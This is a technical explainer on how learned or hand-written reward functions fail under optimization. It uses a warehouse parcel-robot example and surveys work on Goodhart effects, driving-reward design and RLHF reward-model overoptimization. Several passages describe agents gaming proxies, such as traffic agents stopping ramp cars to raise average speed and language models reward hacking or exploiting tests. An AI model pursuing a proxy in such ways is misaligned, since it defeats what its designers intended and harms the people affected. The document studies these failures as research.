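Suppose a faulty proximity sensor logs a few near passes that never happened. These false readings appear only on routes the operator drove, so the operator seems to prefer routes with near passes, and the fitted weight on near passes is +0.5. A fourth new option, G, delivers 60 parcels for 14 units of energy and makes 30 near passes. It scores 60 − 28 + 15 = 47, slightly ahead of F at 46.5, but G's true value is 60 − 28 − 150 = −118.

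Compared with F, the robot makes ten fewer deliveries, saves no energy and passes close to people 21 more times. Because the weight is now positive, each near pass adds reward, so the number of near passes is limited mainly by how many people the robot can find, whereas with a weight of zero it depended on how useful they were for delivering parcels.

If the first two weights are correct, the robot's choice depends on the estimated near-pass weight as follows:

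| Estimated near-pass weight | Robot's choice | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Below −3 | D | 26 |
| −3 to −1.43 | E | 22 |
| −1.43 to 0.48 | F | −3 |
| Above 0.48 | G | −118 |

The true weight is −5, but any estimate below −3 leads to the best option, so the learner can be wrong by almost two parcels per near pass and still choose it. The largest-margin estimate of −1/3, which was enough to break the tie with B, still leads to F. A small shift from 0.4 to 0.5 then loses another 115. The learner's options determine where these boundaries fall, and therefore how accurate the estimate must be.

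### Exploitation does not have to do harm

A simple geometric case shows that a learner with badly wrong weights can optimize arbitrarily hard without hurting the demonstrator.

Let the true weights have length 1. Let the estimate equal the true weights plus an error perpendicular to them with squared length 8, so most of the estimate is error. By Pythagoras, ŵ has length √(1 + 8) = 3. Suppose the learner can move a distance ρ from the demonstrator's feature expectations in any direction. It moves along ŵ, so d = ρŵ/3, which gives

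promised gain = ŵ·d = 9ρ/3 = 3ρ

true gain = w*·d = ρ/3

The learner achieves only a ninth of the promised gain and a third of what it could have achieved with the true weights. But the true gain is positive and keeps rising as ρ increases. With a perpendicular error of squared length 99, the promised gain would be 10ρ and the true gain ρ/10. Most of the learner's effort goes to things the demonstrator doesn't care about, which wastes that effort but does no damage.

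This result depends on being able to move equally far in every direction. In practice features often move together. To see the effect, put the true direction on one axis and the error direction on the other, and let the learner reach every displacement with dᵀA⁻¹d ≤ ρ², where A has ones on its diagonal and −c elsewhere. With c = 0 this is the circle from before. With c above zero it is a tilted ellipse, in which policies that score high in the error direction tend to score low in the true one. The true gain of the learner's favorite policy is then

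ρ(1 − c√8)/√(9 − 2c√8)

which is negative once c exceeds 1/√8, or about 0.35. At c = 0.5 the promised gain is 2.5ρ and the true gain is −0.17ρ, so optimizing harder now makes things worse. In the warehouse, near passes rise with deliveries because the fast routes run past people, and this is why F does harm even though its near-pass weight is only zero.

A wrong sign can also turn waste into loss, although one wrong sign isn't always enough. On the circle, the true gain is negative only if ŵ·w* is negative. For ŵ = (1, −2, 0.5) and w* = (1, −2, −5), this product is 1 + 4 − 2.5 = 2.5, so a robot that could move equally far in every direction would still help the operator on balance. It would do harm only if the near-pass weight in ŵ exceeded +1. G is so bad because the robot can easily produce near passes. It can add 30 of them, but it improves on B by only 14 parcels.

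The circle also assumes that the demonstrator left room for improvement in every direction. A demonstrator already close to the best possible trade-off leaves much less room, and most displacements then lose something of value.

### When the learner really does better

Option D is the result people hope for when they let a learner go beyond its demonstrations. The robot delivers four more parcels than the operator, with the same energy and no near passes. The true gain is 4w₁, and the operator's choices already showed that w₁ is not negative. Errors in the energy weight or the near-pass weight don't affect this gain.

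Even without new options, a learner can do better than a noisy demonstrator by avoiding its mistakes. At T = 1, the operator's choices average about 21.6 in true value, while a robot that always picks B gets 22.

Brown and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an improvement when the estimated reward is linear and the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1:

(best possible true value) − (demonstrator's true value) > ε_Φ + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)

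Here ε_Φ is the largest difference in any one feature expectation between the truly best policy and the learner's policy, and ε_R is the largest error in the estimated reward in any state. The right-hand side is an upper bound on how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. If the demonstrator falls short by more than that, the learner must do better than the demonstrator. An improvement is easier to guarantee over a poor demonstrator than over a good one, because the guarantee tolerates larger errors in the estimated reward when the demonstrator is poor.

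The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the warehouse, the operator falls only 4 short of the best option. A robot that picks D matches the best policy, so ε_Φ is zero. But the other term covers the worst error on any route, including routes the robot never takes, and the estimate overvalues F by 45. So the condition fails by a wide margin, even though D improves on the operator's choice.

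A more useful test for options like D requires knowing only the signs of the weights. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if it knows which features help and which hurt. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses a similar idea. If the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost, its behavior is acceptable under any positive weighting of those costs. D passes this test, while E and F fail because they use more energy and make near passes. The test is cautious and also rejects trades the demonstrator would gladly make, such as one extra unit of energy for ten parcels.

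Experiments also show gains. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), a learner received demonstrations ranked from worst to best and inferred a reward from the ranking. Its policies performed significantly better than the demonstrations on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The learner surpassed the demonstrator when the inferred reward correlated strongly with the true reward, including for trajectories better than any demonstration.

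Brown and colleagues then removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and assumes that noisier behavior is worse. Features that become more common with noise get lower weights. Policies trained on the inferred reward significantly outperformed the demonstrator on simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

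Whether this would help the parcel robot depends on where the noisy copies drive. In aisles with people, noisier copies would presumably make more near passes, so the learner would infer a negative weight on near passes. In empty aisles, there would be no near passes at any noise level. Brown and colleagues suggest that a feature equally common at all noise levels probably doesn't matter and can be ignored, but ignoring near passes would repeat the earlier mistake if the robot is about to enter busy aisles.

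### Exchange rates in driving rewards

Any linear reward implies exchange rates between its features, and a person can check them without knowing the true weights. The robot's estimate of (1, −2, 0) implies that avoiding a near pass is worth zero parcels, which no warehouse manager would accept.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of check on published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Nine gave enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

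The reward functions that Knox and colleagues list penalized collisions only lightly. The last column lists what a car could do to offset the penalty.

| Driving task | Penalty for a collision | What earns it back |
|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator | 0.00002 for total damage | 0.02 millimeters of progress |
| Roundabout | 10 | about 0.2 seconds at 5 meters per second |
| Town driving from camera images | 100 for hitting a vehicle or person | under 0.2 seconds at 60 kilometers per hour |
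| Town driving with traffic lights | 1 | 0.1 seconds at the desired speed |
| Highway | 10 | 20 overtakes |

In all five tasks a collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned afterward. For a one-kilometer trip in CARLA, Knox and colleagues calculate a score of 1,003 for arriving safely, 501 for crashing halfway and zero for staying parked. Nearly all of the difference between arriving and crashing halfway comes from lost progress rather than the collision penalty, so a crash just before the destination would lower the score very little.

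The two remaining reward functions preferred staying parked to a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. One was for crossing an intersection. A crash scores −10.1, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a successful crossing scores 0.8. Driving and waiting are equally good when the probability p of success satisfies

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. On a path of roughly 20 meters, this is one collision every 0.11 kilometers. The other reward function, for driving through crowds, accepts one collision every 1.02 kilometers. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, even this stricter one would approve a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

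These figures describe simulator research published between 2017 and 2020, so they don't measure the cars now on the road. They also don't show how often inverse reinforcement learning produces such weights, because people chose these weights by hand. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had each written a linear reward and adjusted its weights or features until the trained car behaved acceptably.

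This procedure tests the weights only on the behavior a particular learner produces. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, and suggest that designers would have noticed and removed any by adjusting the reward. The same weights could still fail with a stronger optimizer. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the cars they use for tuning.

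One practical argument for a low collision penalty is that a car still learning to drive crashes often, and if the penalty is very high it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty would then have to rise as the car improves, whereas how bad a collision is doesn't depend on the driver's skill. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or using a low penalty early in training and raising it to its true value.

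Research on the problem has continued. Knox co-wrote *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that no existing standard for autonomous driving defined safety in a form that designers could use in a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a numerical check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of possible behaviors with a reward function's ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extended the work from tuning rewards to learning them.

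The coefficient is based on Kendall's tau-b, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1 (perfect agreement). For the parcel robot, the tau-b between true and estimated values is 1 for A, B and C, but about −0.55 for B, D, E and F. The weights that lead the robot to F would pass a check limited to the operator's own options, so the person doing the ranking also needs to see what the stronger learner would do.

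## Predicting when true reward starts to fall

As the parcel robot moves from option B to D, E and F, its score keeps rising, but the true value rises from 22 to 26, then falls to 22 and −3. This is a *Goodhart effect*, in which true reward rises and then falls as a learner optimizes harder for a *proxy*, or stand-in.

The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Undetermined weights account for only some of the reasons a proxy can collapse.

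### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The warehouse examples here are new.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Warehouse example | Do undetermined weights cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The energy weight is slightly off, and the robot picks the route that this error flatters most | Yes, when the data determine a weight only roughly |
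| Extremal | Optimization leads to situations where the old relationship fails | Routes E and F include near passes, which the operator's routes never did | Yes |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | The robot scans the same parcel twice | No |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals games the measure | Staff with a delivery quota split one order into several parcels | No |

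In the regressional model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. An option with a very high score probably has both a high true value and an error that raised its score, so we should expect its true value to be lower than its score. If the noise is normally distributed, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected true value, but the learner gains less than the score predicts.

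Other kinds of noise can be worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which version holds depends on how often very large errors occur. The robot's error is five parcels for every near pass, so large errors are common if many routes run past a lot of people.

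Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two cases. In a *change of regime*, the relationship is different in the new region, as when an instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In *model insufficiency*, the true relationship stays the same, but the original observations weren't enough to learn it. An undetermined weight is a case of model insufficiency. The operator's weight on near passes is −5 everywhere, but it couldn't be inferred from any choice among A, B and C. A change of regime would require the operator's weights to change, which can't happen when the linear reward is fixed.

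*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and says that extremal failures often come with little warning. In the warehouse there is no warning, because the estimated values of A, B and C are exactly right.

Causal and adversarial failures would remain even if the learner knew the true weights, because they occur when features stop measuring what they are meant to measure. For example, if deliveries are counted by scans, scanning one parcel twice earns the reward for two deliveries, whatever positive weight deliveries have.

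### Following the proxy to the edge

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises before it falls. The paper describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. This is a set of feature expectations with one feature for every state-action pair, so any reward defined on those pairs is linear in it.

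1. The occupancy measures of all policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Each corner is a policy that never randomizes.
2. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far it lies in that direction. A learner that starts inside the polytope and climbs as steeply as possible moves straight along the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too.
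3. Eventually the learner reaches a face and can't go straight on. It turns and slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. True reward may keep rising, or it may now fall.
4. The learner turns again at each new face until it reaches the best corner for the proxy. After every turn, the proxy rises more slowly for the same distance traveled, and there is a new chance that true reward will fall.

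True reward can fall along a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. For example, if the proxy points 30 degrees away from the perpendicular, a true reward 20 degrees from the proxy must keep rising, while one 40 degrees away may fall. The angle to the perpendicular is smaller on later faces, so a fall becomes more likely.

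The robot's move from B to D resembles the first stretch, where it delivers more parcels without adding near passes. At D, it has made all the improvements it can in the empty aisles, so it can deliver more parcels only by using busy aisles, which leads to near passes.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the effect is in small generated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each one, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points.

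That percentage depends heavily on how the proxies were built, since a proxy close to the true reward rarely causes a drop, so it doesn't estimate how often rewards learned from people would fail. The comparisons between environments are more informative. Drops were larger when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was larger (a correlation of 0.29) and slightly larger when the agent cared more about the distant future (0.07). The number of states made no detectable difference.

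### When to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a move from one policy to another could lower true reward exactly when

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy)

The left side equals the length of the proxy times the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the move. The true reward may be up to θ further from the move than the proxy is. If the move is more than 90° − θ from the proxy, some possible true reward is more than 90° from the move and therefore falls. The cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ, which gives the right side.

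The learner stops just before the first move that satisfies the inequality. Proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest climb, so this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost an average of about 10 percent of true reward in random networks, 20 percent in trees, 30 percent in ordinary grids and 44 percent in grids with a cliff. The losses varied widely between runs. In random networks the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, and in some grids stopping early raised true reward by as much as 62 percent.

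The rule gives up potential gains in true reward because it halts as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. If the actual angle is larger than the designer's value of θ, the rule may not prevent the drop. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach to training. Its method estimates how often the policy takes each action in each state, constructs a worst-case reward from that estimate, and updates the policy to do better under that reward.

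### Why one angle is too crude for the robot

We can apply the stopping rule to the parcel robot by measuring distance in feature expectations. The angle between the estimated weights (1, −2, 0) and the true weights (1, −2, −5) satisfies

cos θ = 5 / (√5 · √30) ≈ 0.41

so θ is about 66 degrees. The right side of the rule is then 0.913 × 2.236, or about 2.04. The robot's possible steps compare with it as follows:

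| Step | Change in (parcels, energy, near passes) | Estimated gain | Distance | Gain per unit of distance | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to D | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4 |
| D to E | (8, 1, 2) | 6 | 8.3 | 0.72 | −4 |
| E to F | (12, 1, 7) | 10 | 13.9 | 0.72 | −25 |

Every step falls below 2.04, so the robot has to stay at B. The rule blocks the two harmful steps, but it also blocks the harmless move to D.

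It blocks D because some weight vector within 66 degrees of the estimate makes D worse than B. One example is (−1, −2, 0), which is 53 degrees away and describes an operator who dislikes delivering parcels. The operator's choice of B over A and C had already ruled out that vector, but the angle doesn't include that information. The angle treats an error in the parcel weight as just as plausible as an equal error in the near-pass weight.

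The angle also excludes some weights that are consistent with the demonstrations. An operator with weights (1, −2, −40) would also choose B, but these weights are 87 degrees from the estimate. To include every near-pass weight that fits the demonstrations, the designer would have to raise θ toward 90 degrees, where the rule permits almost no movement.

The choice of units also affects the result. Suppose the learner counts near passes in tenths, so that each one adds ten units and the true weight per unit is −0.5. The operator and the robot are unchanged, but the angle falls to 12.6 degrees and the right side of the rule is 0.49. Gain per unit of distance is still 1.00 from B to D, but it drops to 0.28 from D to E and 0.14 from E to F. The robot therefore stops at D, which is the best outcome.

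Finer units help because they lengthen any move that involves near passes without lengthening the move to D. A designer who doesn't know the true weights can't calculate either angle, but can see which features barely varied in the demonstrations. Measuring each feature relative to the demonstrator's spread, as the standard error of the promised gain does, lengthens moves in those features. Checking each move against the weights consistent with the demonstrations, without using the angle, is more direct.

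### Omitted attributes

The stopping rule assumes that the learner's abilities stay fixed while it optimizes harder. Researchers have also asked what happens as the learner becomes more capable.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early theoretical answer. It models a world with several attributes that a person values, such as the diversity of recommended content and the well-being of a community. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimization settles at a fixed point, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

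Their example is a recommendation system with four equally valuable attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

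The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or bad, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. This happens, for example, when each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less or requires giving up more of the others.

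Putting zero weight on near passes is an omission of this kind, with safety as the omitted attribute. The theorem assumes that giving up more of an omitted attribute always yields more of a counted one. That isn't always true in the warehouse, which is why the robot makes no more than the nine near passes in F.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in true reward. If near passes must stay at zero, the robot can choose only B or D, and it picks D. The person can also regularly update the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react.

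### Abrupt changes in trained agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of capability experimentally. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

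True reward fell as agents became more capable under five of the nine proxies, and under four of these the drop was abrupt. In one traffic task, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller neural networks let the cars they control merge, which briefly slows the traffic. Larger ones stop those cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never slow down. This raises the average speed but leaves the people on the ramp stuck.

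The results differ by type of error. Four proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong relative importance, the closest match to an inaccurate weight, and only one of these led to a drop in true reward. The pandemic proxy left out political cost, which is closer to setting an undetermined weight to zero, and it produced an abrupt drop. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular while few people were visibly ill.

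Nine proxies are too few to show which type of error is more dangerous, and the results also depend on how capability increases. Pan and colleagues list the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement among the harmless ones. But when they trained an agent on a proxy of this kind for longer, true reward rose and then fell.

Such changes can be abrupt partly because the best policy for a linear proxy is a corner of the polytope, and a small gain in ability can make a different corner reachable. For example, as soon as the robot can enter busy aisles, it switches from D to F and true value drops by 29. No one could have predicted this drop from the robot's earlier deliveries.

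Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would not predict the fall. In most of the tasks where Pan and colleagues saw true reward drop, the two had a strong positive correlation across the agents' runs. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than chance on at least one task.

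More recent work on language models has produced mixed results. Much of it concerns *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. In one test environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found hacking only above a certain model size, which resembles the abrupt changes reported in 2022. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on tests they could see and their scores on hidden tests, although no model closed the gap.

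Two other studies suggest that model size is only one of several causes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent under the better of two rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) first trained models on examples of cheating. Of those with seven or eight billion parameters, all but Llama 3.1 8B later exploited the proxy, and the study attributes such differences to a mix of size, architecture and earlier training data. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists studies with conflicting results, including some on overoptimized reward models.

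Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of capability. A stronger coding model may pursue its score more effectively, but it may also better understand what the instructions were meant to achieve. *SpecBench* gives this better understanding as one reason for its result. A learner that has already fixed its linear weights can get better at planning, but it won't reconsider its zero weight on near passes, so the 2022 experiments are the closer comparison.

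### When a fixed objective becomes catastrophic

The most general warning about capability comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind provably does worse than an agent that knows nothing.

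The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot with random motor commands will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The *primordial value* V̄ is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. Such an agent may rearrange the world, and a random rearrangement is usually bad. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two baselines.

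The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two biased coins are when their chances of landing heads are the two probabilities shown. The number p measures *attainability*. A capable agent aiming for a given outcome has some chance of reaching it, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest such chance across all outcomes.

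For example, if V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The number is large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The agent probably can't reach any given good outcome, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/p good outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one complete future might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of futures. This seems to overstate what is needed. The proxy only has to identify some safe outcome in each case, and if one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about ten bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

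A second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure give a better result than V₀, as long as the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that level. Limited optimization also helps in the warehouse, where a robot confined to the empty aisles gains 4 and one that can also use the busy aisles loses 25.

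### Does the theorem apply to a linear reward?

The theorem's central assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. A linear reward with few features is close to the opposite extreme. The true values of A, B and E, which are 20, 22 and 22, determine all three of the operator's weights, and the weights give the values of D, F, G and every other route.

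Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups, and rewards are equal within each group and independent between groups. A linear reward doesn't satisfy this assumption either, because the same few weights determine the reward in every group.

A linear reward therefore needs far less information. Fifteen weights at ten bits each take 150 bits. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted gain is at most the length of the weight error times the length of the displacement. If a more capable learner can move ten times as far, the weights must be ten times as accurate to keep the same bound. That takes only about 3.3 more bits per weight, so the amount of information needed doesn't become prohibitive.

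Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit better than others. The objective is fixed in advance if the learner infers its weights once and never revises them. However, the theorem also requires the attainable outcomes to be independent of what people want, and a manager who keeps people out of the robot's aisles violates this. There must also be a gap between the two baselines, with random weights doing worse on average than standing still. There is no gap when the learner can move equally far in every direction, because random weights are then as likely to help as to harm. The gap appears when harm is easier to produce than benefit. In the warehouse, for example, random weights reward near passes half the time, and the robot can easily make 30 of them.

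The theorem therefore doesn't show that a linear reward in a few known features must end in catastrophe. The parcel robot instead fails because the operator's choices among A, B and C give it no information about near passes. It needs only a few bits, since any estimate below −3 leads it to D.

This conclusion holds only if the true reward is linear in the listed features. If the operator also cares about fragile goods, blocked fire exits and many other things the learner never recorded, the 150 bits are a very short description of a complicated reward. Marklund and colleagues warn about this situation.

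## Comparing this with overoptimized reward models

The parcel robot needs only three weights because someone has already listed the features that matter, but nobody has such a list for what makes a good answer to a question. Developers of language models therefore usually learn the features and weights together from people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on the resulting reward model. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It often produces its own Goodhart effect, called *reward-model overoptimization*. Undetermined weights seem like a natural explanation, and part of the mathematics carries over.

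### From comparisons to a linear reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers written by people. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and people choose between two at a time. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

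In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. We can't tell from this one comparison which of those differences mattered.

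The reward model usually assumes that a person picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it matches the earlier model of a noisy demonstrator with two options and T = 1. The operator's true values for B and A differ by 2, so an operator who compared them would pick B 88 percent of the time.

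Developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number. The earlier layers turn a prompt x and an answer y into a list of features φ(x, y), with 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The new layer computes w·φ(x, y), a linear reward on learned features. The scores of two answers differ by w·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), so if the features stay fixed, fitting w is a logistic regression on feature differences. Only the differences within the compared pairs constrain w.

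For the parcel robot, comparisons among A, B and C leave the near-pass weight undetermined, just as the operator's choices did. Comparing two busy routes doesn't help if both have five near passes, because the difference in near passes is still zero. Comparing F with E helps because the difference is (12, 1, 7), so an operator who prefers E shows that 12w₁ + w₂ + 7w₃ ≤ 0. With the first two weights at 1 and −2, the near-pass weight is at most −1.43, which is where the robot stops choosing F. An advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that the operator doesn't have to drive either route.

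### What a good fit guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what n comparisons tell a learner when the true reward is linear in fixed features. Let xᵢ be the feature difference in the i-th pair, Σ the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and e = ŵ − w* the error in the weights. They measure the error by

√(eᵀΣe) = √((1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ·e)²)

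The right-hand side is the typical error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs that people compared. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most about a constant times √((k + log(1/δ))/n) for k features. The constant grows quickly with the size of the largest possible reward.

The reward model therefore becomes accurate on the kinds of pairs it learned from. If no pair differed in some direction, the error in that direction adds nothing to the sum, however large it is.

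A policy trained on the best-fitting weights can still fail. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four answers and true weights of −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every answer and plays no role.)

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

A person compares answers 1 and 2 many times, and answers 2 and 3 once. The repeated comparisons reveal only the second weight, so the estimate of the first weight depends on a single judgment. Answer 3 is better than answer 2, but a Bradley–Terry rater picks answer 2 about 27 percent of the time. When that happens, the best fit gives the first feature the largest positive weight the designer allows. The learner then picks answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with answer 4. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 don't correct the mistake, so the average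 loss stays above 0.1 however many there are.

Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner succeeds here. It scores each policy by its lowest value over the weights that fit the comparisons. Answers 1 and 2 keep a penalty for the doubtful first weight, while the penalty on answer 4 shrinks as 1/√n. In general, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most a constant times

√((k + log(1/δ))/n) · √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

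where d is the displacement of the best policy from a reference point that the designer chooses. The *coverage condition* requires the second factor to be limited. It has the same form as the factor in the standard error of the promised gain, with differences between compared answers replacing variation in the demonstrator's behavior. Only the best policy needs good coverage. Policies that exploit gaps in the data may have very poor coverage, and their penalties are then large.

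Zhu and colleagues connect the failure of the plain best fit to the overoptimization researchers had already measured in language models. The four-answer example proves that sparse data can cause such a failure, but not that it caused the overoptimization in those experiments.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made these measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the *gold* model and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

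They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's parameters. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n they calculated K = log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000.

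With s = √K, the gold score followed these formulas. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Method | Gain in gold score | Peak at | Back to the starting score at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | s(α − βs) | s = α/(2β) | s = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | s(α − β log s) | s = exp(α/β − 1) | s = exp(α/β) |

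If the formulas keep holding, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the divergence of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal values of K don't mean equal optimization pressure.

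Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This differs from the abrupt drops that Pan and colleagues found with larger agents, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

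### Why the gold score falls

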